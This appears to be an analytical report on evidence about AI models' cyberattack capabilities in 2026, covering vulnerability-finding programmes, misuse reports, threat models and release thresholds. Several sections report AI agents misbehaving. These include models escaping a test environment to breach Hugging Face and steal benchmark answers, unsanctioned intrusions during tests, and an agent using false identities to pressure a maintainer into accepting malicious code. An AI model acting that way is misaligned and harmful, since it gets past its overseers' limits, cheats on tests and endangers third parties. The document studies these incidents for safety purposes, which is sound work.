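In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models to find and fix flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives these counts for November 2.

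| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Listed as withdrawn | 419 |
| Listed but not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

The fix rate depends on the denominator. The 217 fixes are 0.57% of all findings, 3.0% of those in the ledger and 4.3% of those that maintainers have received. The last figure is the best of the three measures of how maintainers respond, while the first mostly reflects how few findings have reached them.

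People are the main bottleneck in reviewing and fixing flaws. Poireault reports that by October 8, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. A low number of fixes is therefore weak evidence that the flaws are false or harmless.

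The ledger also omits some fixes. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* notes that not every patch gets a public advisory. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch their own products, and those fixes never appear in the ledger. Anthropic has pointed to a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in the project's success.

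The project's best-known critic is Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he calculates that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between September 8 and November 2 but only 15 fixes. He also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are true positives. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the matter too, but anyone can check its arithmetic against the ledger.

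Results from the curl project give some support to Garrity's doubts. Of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. The confirmation rate was 24% among the 25 decided reports, compared with 15–16% for curl's incoming reports in the spring. Few projects have had as much scrutiny as curl, so a scanner might do better on software that has been examined less.

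By VulnCheck's count, duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in the same two months. Garrity thinks that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If he's right, many duplicates are real flaws, and an attacker could have found them too.

None of these counts measures exploitation. Most of the entries are claims that a flaw exists. In Anthropic's own tests, the Mythos models made some progress on far more targets than they could take control of.

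### How many flaws attackers use

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Although the share of flaws that were exploited held steady, the total number of flaws more than doubled. If the share was 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. Defenders have to deal with those flaws and rule out a much larger number of others.

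The 1.4% counts only flaws that somebody has observed being attacked. It omits exploits that nobody noticed and exploits that their owners haven't used, so it isn't the share of flaws that someone could exploit. It also depends on what attackers need as well as what they can do, since a criminal who already has a reliable way into a common product has little reason to develop 50 more. Attackers have had only a few weeks to exploit flaws recorded in November, so the share for 2026 may still rise.

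The share also doesn't show who wrote the exploits, since it would be the same whether attackers used AI for all of the 1,400 flaws or none of them. It is evidence against the prediction that attackers would quickly exploit most flaws once models could write exploits. That hadn't happened by November 2026, even though Xiao and colleagues had found that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits within hours.

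Garrity applies a similar test to flaws credited to Anthropic. He has traced 442, about twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger, and found that attackers exploited two of them, or 0.45%. At the general rate of 1.4%, we would expect about six. Two or fewer would happen by chance about one time in twenty, so this suggests, though not strongly, that these flaws are less attractive to attackers.

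The number may also be low because Anthropic reports these flaws privately, so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn of them. If that works, few of the flaws should appear in attacks, however dangerous they were. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if attackers had the same model and kept its findings secret, though Garrity treats them as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

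### Reports of misuse

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The report attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

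The report gives a rough number of targets, which most misuse reports don't. But the share of the work the model did is hard to interpret. A model can carry out most of the actions in an intrusion because it repeats simple ones thousands of times, while a person makes the few choices that decide the result. To judge how much the model mattered, we would need to know how well the same group would have done without it.

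Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as login details that didn't work. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The admission is more believable because ARTEMIS had the same problem on the university network, and because Anthropic had an interest in presenting the model as powerful.

Outside researchers were sceptical, as Ars Technica reported in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). They objected that Anthropic hadn't published the technical evidence others would need to identify the campaign and check Anthropic's account. They also doubted that the campaign was much of an advance, since the attackers relied on widely available tools and most of the attempts failed. The first objection is stronger. Familiar tools are no reason to dismiss the campaign,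 because a model that only makes ordinary attacks cheaper could still cause a lot of harm.

Lin and colleagues draw a different lesson from such reports. They note that leading models scored around 50% or below on several benchmarks in 2025, when attackers were already using AI successfully, and suggest that the benchmarks leave out important parts of real attacks. That is plausible, but attackers may also have used the models for work that those benchmarks were not designed to measure, such as writing persuasive messages or sorting stolen files.

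Reports from 2026 need the same care, because "misuse" covers much more than exploits. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026) describes faked documents and false journalist identities, which have no bearing on attack code. The June case Fadilpašić reported, of a beginner whose agents did most of the work, is more relevant, but we can't tell from one known case how many other beginners tried and gave up.

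AI developers also see only what happens on their own services. An attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no records with the model's developer. As downloadable models improve, developers' reports could show less misuse while the true amount rises.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows how loosely people use the phrase "AI attack". Hackers stole about $6.3 billion in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Futurism reported that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

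The dispute is about how much that tool mattered. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The tool belonged to Binance, so the AI was part of what the attackers exploited. On either account, the theft is evidence that AI tools can create new weaknesses in a company, but not that a model can write exploits, regardless of the amount stolen.

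### The Hugging Face intrusion

The clearest field evidence so far came by accident, from an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), the company concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the entire attack, but it didn't know which model was involved.

Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. According to the security company Elastic, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym with reduced refusals. The models used a previously unknown flaw to leave OpenAI's research environment and then attacked Hugging Face. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the goal was to cheat on the test by stealing its answers.

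*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the agents gained administrator control of some of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have altered its private source code. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that they reached five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym or CyberGym. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

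This is much stronger evidence of operational capability than a high score on ExploitGym would have been, because the target was a real company with working defences. The agents had to choose their own route, link many steps and find what they were looking for. The case also counters the objection to cyber ranges that models succeed only on networks designed for them to attack.

OpenAI's models presumably attempted ExploitGym tasks many times, so one known intrusion doesn't show how reliably agents can break into real systems. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many similar attempts failed. Hugging Face also considers AI platforms unusually exposed because they process data that strangers upload, so the same agents might have failed against a bank.

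It is also unclear how much each model contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol never reached the goal on AISI's Zero Energy range, yet it was one of the models involved in a deep intrusion into Hugging Face. The unreleased model may have done the difficult parts, or Hugging Face may have been an easier target than Zero Energy. Either way, testing GPT-5.6 Sol still required care, even though it had failed on a hard range.

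The intrusion provides some of the information about defenders that Zero Energy couldn't. According to Elastic, the agents moved through the internal systems from roughly July 9 to 13, which included a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring eventually detected them and the company removed their access, but by then they had apparently reached the data they were looking for. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

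Investigators could reconstruct the attack because Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Even so, the company needed OpenAI's admission to learn which models were responsible. A criminal wouldn't have come forward, and the case would have been counted in the statistics as an AI attack by an unknown model. If the target had kept poorer logs, it might not have been counted at all.

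### Successes that went unnoticed

Developers can overlook real intrusions even when they have complete records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet.

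Anthropic found three of the cases in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, and the company found the fourth case, from January, only in August. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

For about seven months, nobody at Anthropic knew that one of its models had broken into a real system. The affected organisation may not have known either, and most victims don't have a developer searching transcripts for evidence of the attack. Dividing the four cases by 481 million transcripts doesn't give a success rate, because in nearly all of those transcripts the model had no reason to attack anything.

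Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports another unplanned intrusion, in which an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), this happened on June 18 while the agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal OpenAI project, and disclosure was again slow, taking three months. The case is worrying because nobody had given the agent a hacking task. It is weaker evidence of exploit skill than the Hugging Face intrusion, since a poorly protected portal might be easy to breach.

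### The incident at the AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes its own incident in late July, including the failures and the number of runs. Seven models attempted a security challenge on two ranges over 122 runs. The agents had internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

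| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some of the actions had limited effects.

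The 21% for Mythos 5 is the share of runs in which the model did something outside its task, whether or not that worked, so it isn't a success rate. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. A single decision could therefore affect several runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort.

In some runs, a misconfiguration also made agents believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, which gave them a reason to look outside it. This can't explain all of the misbehavior, because agents misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions. But the rate in a correctly configured test could be quite different.

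The incident shows that Mythos 5 could sustain a long attack that combined code with deception, but not that such an attack would succeed. The malicious code failed because a person looked at it carefully, a defence that ExploitGym and Zero Energy don't include. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert. A busier or less suspicious maintainer might have approved the code.

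The incident is better evidence of the model's conduct than of its skill. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it targeted weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model's belief that it is in a test therefore does little to protect people outside the test.

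### Realistic tests after the incidents

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and had resumed most of its testing by October 1. It added live monitoring of tests, reviewed how it designs them, and now requires a specific justification for internet access, which it used to allow by default.

An attacker can look up documentation and download tools, so an offline test may understate what a model could help them do. But testing offline also prevents models from searching for published solutions, which inflated scores on Cybench and other public benchmarks. AISI's November tests on Zero Energy ran offline, so they gave better evidence than online tests would have of what the models could do by themselves, but weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with them.

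ARTEMIS suggests that close human supervision is another way to keep tests realistic. Its researchers had the university's permission, watched every agent session and could stop an agent in three independent ways, and no agent went out of scope. This takes a lot of labour, since watching GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would have taken roughly 185 hours, assuming the median run was typical. People may also be too slow to stop a 2026 model that takes thousands of actions, so testers would still need automatic limits on where it can connect.

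Supervision can reduce realism, as it did when the university's IT staff approved actions they would normally have blocked. Deception is even harder to test, because an evaluator can't let an agent manipulate strangers. Volunteers could play the maintainers, but they would know they were in a study and might be more suspicious than usual.

The new rules also make it harder to compare models over time. A newer model that AISI tests offline may score lower than an older one it tested with internet access before the incident, even if the newer model is more capable. AISI would have to retest the older model under the new conditions to separate the effect of the rules from a change in ability.

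## Turning measurements into a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what limits them now and which of those limits an AI model removes. How much a test score matters therefore depends on the attacker. A model that builds browser exploits does little for a gang that already gets into companies with stolen passwords. It could do much more for a spy agency that wants to read one minister's phone and has no way in.

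### What operations need besides exploits

In *No Shortcuts* (2022), the political scientist Max Smeets argues that exploits are one of five things a state needs to run cyber operations, along with people, tools, infrastructure and organisation. *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (2021), published by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, also has five categories. Finding and exploiting flaws is one, and the others are developing malware, controlling compromised machines, managing operations, and training and support.

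The table sets Smeets's five needs against the tests described so far.

| Need | Tests that measure part of it | What the tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| People | Uplift trials | Recruitment, trust and months of practice |
| Exploits | ExploitGym, ExploitBench, FrontierCyber | Reliability on many differently configured machines |
| Tools | Cyber ranges, where models sometimes build their own | Whether a tool stays undetected for weeks |
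| Infrastructure | None directly | Getting servers, accounts and payment channels that investigators can't trace |
| Organisation | None | Choosing targets, dividing the work, and using what the attack obtains |

The AISI incident provides some accidental evidence on infrastructure, since agents there set up accounts and false identities on the real internet. Nobody has published a test of organisation, although it may be what limits some attackers most. For example, a ransomware group has to negotiate with its victims and launder the payments, and better exploits don't help with either task.

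Tests also concentrate on the start of an intrusion. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, by Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, argues that most of an attacker's work comes after the first break-in, while many benchmarks stop there or use a single machine. It cites a 2016 estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their time moving between machines. It also notes that intruders went undetected for a median of 11 days in 2024, and that attackers often get in through known flaws, stolen passwords or deceptive messages.

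The 80% figure is old and comes from a security company, and time spent undetected isn't the same as time spent working. The criticism of benchmarks is also less true now that cyber ranges such as The Last Ones and Zero Energy test movement through a network, but it still applies to the exploit benchmarks that developers quote most often.

### Which stages cost the most

If a model fully automates one stage of an attack, the attacker saves only the time and effort that stage used to take. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's approach to testing on this idea. The approach is to identify the stages that had kept most people from carrying out complex attacks, and then test whether models make those stages easier.

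The researchers used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other records of real attacks, to choose seven common types of attack. Some of the cases came from known government-backed groups' use of Google's Gemini models. The Gemini cases show what those groups asked for help with, including research on targets, scripts and more persuasive messages, but not how often the help worked or what attackers did with models that Google couldn't observe.

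The team asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate what each stage of 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, would cost a typical Google security expert who had no AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack's code and materials | 9 of 13 | 36% |
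| Researching the target | 7 | 19% |
| Carrying out the final goal | 5 | 18% |
| Triggering the exploit on the target | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling compromised machines | 3 | 6% |
| Installing lasting access | 2 | 3% |

Much of the work of writing an exploit falls under preparation, so the 10% for triggering it understates the cost of exploits. But even if a model made all preparation free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. That saving would be useful to a well-funded team but not transformative.

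Cost shares are a poor guide to how much a model helps a beginner. The survey assumed an expert who could pay to complete every stage, but a beginner may be unable to complete one of them at all. A model that gets a beginner through that stage makes the attack possible, even if the stage accounts for 3% of an expert's total cost.

The survey's last three stages add up to only 27%, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the claim that 80% of the work comes after the break-in. The 27% is a share of the estimated effort needed to copy 13 exceptional attacks, while the 80% is a share of attackers' operating time. A threat model for ordinary crime shouldn't rely much on either number.

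Rodriguez and colleagues then gave 50 unpublished exercises to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11. It solved 40% of the tasks about avoiding detection and identification, but only 6.25% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI mainly helped with speed and scale.

By September 2026, the pattern had reversed. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws but 52% on evasion. The exercises differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a change this large suggests that the stage that most limits attackers can change within two years. Testers relying on a list of bottlenecks from early 2025 would now focus on the wrong stage.

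### From benchmark scores to expected damage

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an early attempt to convert test scores into estimates of financial losses. It notes that no cybersecurity benchmark connected particular scores to particular threats, such as whether a model could help a professional to attack a power company. Because there is little historical data, it proposes asking experts, as the US nuclear regulator does when it estimates the risks of power plants.

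Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, produced the most detailed published version. Murray and seven of the co-authors work at SaferAI, a French non-profit. The full team modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, the expected yearly damage is:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

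The team used incident data and expert review to estimate these factors for a world without useful AI. It then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task on Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes. The team assumed that attackers would have the model's full abilities, with no working safeguards.

Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. Each gave a best guess, a low value, a high value and a confidence level for up to 50 combinations of factor and task, then revised them after a group discussion. Because this took so much time, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, to produce estimates at scale. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

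With the best models of October 2025, the estimated damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose again for a hypothetical model that could solve every task. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

The estimates are very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, nine human experts and Claude both made estimates. Their estimates of the chances of success differed by 6% on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger using the experts' estimates than using Claude's. Scenarios that rest on Claude's estimates may therefore understate the risk, or the experts may have overstated it, and nobody has the data to tell which.

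Part of the difficulty comes from averaging. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean depends on the lowest possible value a, the most likely value m and the highest possible value b:

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

As an invented example, suppose an expert thinks AI will most likely lead to 20 new criminal groups, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 300. The mean is 65, more than three times the expert's best guess, and raising the maximum to 600 would increase the mean to 115. The estimate depends heavily on the maximum, which is the number the expert knows least about.

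The inputs are also out of date. Mythos Preview had mastered Cybench by April 2026, so the factors tied to that benchmark are at or near the top of their scale, and the calculation can't distinguish that model from a much stronger one. Benchmarks also cover some stages poorly, and the team had no suitable test of how well a model manipulates people, even though manipulation matters in several of its scenarios.

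Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The strongest argument for their method is one they make themselves, that publishing numbers lets experts find the specific estimate they disagree on. Two people arguing over whether AI makes ransomware more dangerous may find that they agree about success rates and differ only on how many new criminals will appear.

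### A small worked example

A much simpler calculation shows why the choice of stage matters. The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real group. Suppose criminals attack 1,000 organisations, and each attack has to pass four stages:

- It reaches the organisation's systems (90%).
- The exploit works (10%).
- The attackers get from there to something valuable (50%).
- They finish before anyone removes them (40%).

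Multiplying the stages' success rates, as in the earlier attack-chain calculation, gives a 1.8% chance of success per attempt. The expected number of successes in 1,000 attempts is 1,000 × 0.018, or 18.

| Change | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| First stage rises from 90% to 99% | 19.8 |
| Exploit stage rises from 10% to 20% | 36 |
| Attempts rise from 1,000 to 10,000 | 180 |

Improving an already easy stage adds fewer than two successes, while a similar improvement to the exploit stage doubles the total. Raising a stage's success rate from p to 100% can multiply the total by at most 1/p, which is 1.1 for the first stage and 10 for the exploit stage. A model could therefore get the highest score yet on a test of the first stage while leaving the threat almost unchanged.

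The ability to repeat attempts cheaply can matter more than skill. Suppose an expert team succeeds 30% of the time at $50,000 per attempt, while an agent succeeds 1% of the time at $200 per attempt. A budget of $100,000 buys either two attempts by the team, with 0.6 expected successes, or 500 attempts by the agent, with five expected successes.

The agent's advantage depends on having 500 targets equally worth attacking. Against one ministry, early failures would probably alert the defenders, so later attempts would no longer have a 1% chance of success. Repeated attempts also can't overcome limits outside the attack chain. If the group can negotiate with only three victims, the other two of its five successes earn it nothing.

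For similar reasons, Aguirre and colleagues recommend that testers focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly produce more successful attacks.

### Three attackers

Novice attackers usually want quick money or attention and don't care which organisation they attack. They are limited mainly by a lack of knowledge and persistence, and an agent can supply both. The most relevant measurements are tests in which someone with little skill gives an agent a simple instruction, such as RAND's retest with coding agents, and tests of public products with their safeguards on.

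Results for downloadable models also matter, because a novice can use them without a developer watching, and one who can keep trying needs only occasional success. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) describes Booz Allen's test of whether models can take control of a Windows network. By Sanabria's reading of the September charts, Mythos and GPT-6 Astra did so reliably, and GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, did so occasionally.

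Exploits for a fully protected browser matter little to a beginner, who can look for an easier target. No current test covers what happens after a successful break-in. A beginner who steals a company's files still has to turn them into money without getting caught, and many may fail at that step.

A criminal group wants income and already has some skill. Its limits are labour and the number of victims it can handle, so the useful measurements are the cost and time of each successful intrusion into an ordinary, imperfectly maintained network. How quickly a model can turn a new patch into an exploit also matters a great deal. Tests with active defenders would help most, since detection ends many intrusions, but those results don't exist yet for the strongest models.

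Criminal groups can be a threat even with a low success rate, because they can move on to another target after a failure. They also have little use for a zero-day in a hardened phone if an old flaw in a neglected server earns them as much. AI may let these groups attack larger companies than before. Murray and colleagues look for this effect, which a test on a single network can't show, by modeling ransomware against small and large companies separately.

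A state team often wants one particular target and may need to stay hidden inside it for months. It has experts, money and time, but it can run short of working zero-days and of people who can build them. It also has a lot to lose if it is discovered. The relevant results are therefore new flaws found in current products with every protection on, the reliability of the finished exploit, scores on evasion, and how much a model helps experts.

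Partial progress matters more for a state team than for the other attackers, because the team's own specialists can finish an exploit that a model left incomplete. Misuse filters matter less, since a state may train its own model or steal one. Uplift among novices and scores on student exercises are almost irrelevant.

A state with capable models may still face other limits. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, if attackers and defenders both have good tools for finding flaws, the advantage moves to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, operations that affect physical equipment, and insiders. None of the tests described so far measures how much a model helps with recruiting an insider, and Cooling Tower covers industrial equipment only on a small, undefended network.

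### Old flaws and new warnings

Sceptics argue that exploit tests measure a capability attackers don't need. Sanabria observes that old flaws still work well for opportunistic criminals, so they have little reason to ask a model for new ones. By mid-September 2026 he had seen no increase in zero-day use, and he expects attackers to avoid extra work unless they are forced to do it. He also objects that Booz Allen published no costs and apparently had nobody defending the network.

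Other evidence from that month supports him. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin also noted that when models from four developers reached real systems during tests over the summer, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

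That last fact suggests that new exploits were often unnecessary, but also that an agent doesn't need exceptional skill to break into a system. An agent that uses old flaws more cheaply and on more targets could do a lot of harm without finding a zero-day. The reliance on old flaws is therefore a good reason to doubt that exploit scores predict crime, but a weaker reason to expect crime to stay at its present level.

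Sanabria's position also depends on conditions that may be changing. He thinks criminals would quickly adopt AI that could carry out an entire attack, and that costs in the tens of thousands of dollars might discourage them until then. Eleven weeks later, AISI reported a median cost of $168 for taking over the Zero Energy test range. His point about missing defenders applies to that range too.

The NCSC's warnings have become more urgent over the past few years. For the period to 2025, it expected AI to improve existing methods, particularly for researching targets and manipulating people. For the period to 2027, it thought AI tools were highly likely to enable more states and other groups to carry out intrusions. In October 2026, the NCSC still considered AI unlikely to change what attackers want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale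 (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*). The following month, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

In its assessment of December 1, 2026, the NCSC treats Zero Energy as a reason to act immediately. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The NCSC wants organisations to take systems off the internet where they can, replace old ones they can't maintain, and install patches "within hours (rather than days)" on what remains exposed.

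The urgency comes largely from timing. The NCSC cites AISI's finding that downloadable models trail the best ones by four to six months, and an organisation may need longer than that to replace an old system. If it waits for attacks to rise before starting, it will probably be too late. The absence of a rise by September is also weak evidence about the Astra models, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only that month and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

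The two sides disagree less about what to do than about how alarmed to be. Removing exposed systems and patching quickly protects against old flaws as well as new ones. The NCSC acknowledges that its advice isn't new, and a sceptic could follow almost all of it. The main practical disagreement is over whether patching within hours is worth the risk, because it leaves little time to check whether the patch breaks something.

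### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, based on work with the NCSC, describes using them to strengthen systems before an attack, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate the response. A threat model that includes only the attacker's gains will overstate the change in risk, at least for organisations that use these tools.

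In the worked example, the effects of defensive improvements also multiply. Suppose an organisation halves the chance that an attack reaches it, the chance that the exploit works and the chance that the attackers finish in time. Expected successes fall to an eighth, from 18 to 2.25. If cheap agents also raise the number of attempts tenfold, the total becomes 22.5, so the three improvements don't quite make up for the extra attempts.

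Attackers may also find agents easier to deploy than defenders do. According to Martin, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that an attacking agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, while a defending agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the company it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each risky action and take responsibility for it.

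Chismon's argument applies most to automatic responses on live systems. It applies less to finding flaws in source code before release, when developers can test a fix without disrupting customers. He recommends starting with low-risk work, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and judging further automation by criteria that include how far a mistake would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. The NCSC is building a system of defensive agents, Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon says the problem of making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy is still unsolved.

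## Using the evidence in release decisions

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it can carry out serious attacks, and whether users can get it to do so with the safeguards on. A very capable model can still be hard to misuse. ExploitGym and Zero Energy address capability, because the testers switched the misuse filters off. In tests of misuse, testers leave the safeguards on while people or other models try to get past them, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

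One benchmark can measure both a model's skill and the severity of a jailbreak. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's skill on ExploitBench with the access it gives to vetted defenders. It also uses ExploitBench to measure how much of its skill the model keeps when a jailbreak works.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. On one biology test, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level, but it had refused many of the questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. That is an upper bound, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong. Still, a developer who used the lower score could mistake refusals for a lack of ability.

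### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as High if it can build working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. An internal safety group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

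A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. The first condition requires exploits in many systems, so an exploit for one browser wouldn't be enough. The second doesn't mention zero-days, so a model might meet it by combining known flaws in a new way.

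OpenAI judged in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. The table matches the main published evidence to the two conditions.

| Evidence | Result | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | Skill with known flaws, so only indirect support |
| 20 newer V8 flaws | 39.0%, and two zero-days found | First condition, but in one program |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 targets | First condition, but in CTF-style tasks |
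| Browser test | Complete exploit in 41 hours | First condition, on an official release |
| Operating system test | Exploit within 12 hours | First condition, but the attacker needs access to the machine |
| Irregular's multi-stage scenarios | 9 of 10 solved at least once | Closest to the second condition, but not described as hardened |

Sandbox Bench is an internal test built from software similar to components of OpenAI's own systems. All but one of its flaws are zero-days. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only one of the 22 targets. GPT-6 Astra did much better but still failed on more than half.

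The browser and operating system tests are the strongest evidence for the first condition. OpenAI's experts only supervised the model for safety and checked its results. The model had the source code, standard research tools and web access. In the operating system test, it found several new flaws in a hardened configuration and built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI's September 1 announcement described an exploit that combined several flaws, and the system card two days later described one that used a single flaw, but either would support the rating.

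The published evidence doesn't show that the model can exploit "many" systems. OpenAI described its successes on a browser and an operating system, but didn't publish how many products its experts had the model attack or how often the attacks failed. The results also don't cover specialised critical systems, such as those that run power stations.

Outsiders also can't check what "hardened" meant, because OpenAI withheld the product names and configurations to protect systems that might still be unpatched. The precaution is sensible, but it makes independent tests more important. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

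The second condition had even less support in September, since none of the published tests combined a hardened network with only a general goal. Zero Energy came much closer in December, despite its misconfiguration. But a model needs to meet only one condition, and GPT-6 Astra had clearly built zero-day exploits for well-protected software without human ideas. OpenAI reasonably extrapolated its rating from a few striking successes, which did not directly demonstrate everything in the definition.

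### The delay and tiered access

OpenAI began to act before it was sure that its model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that level. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3.

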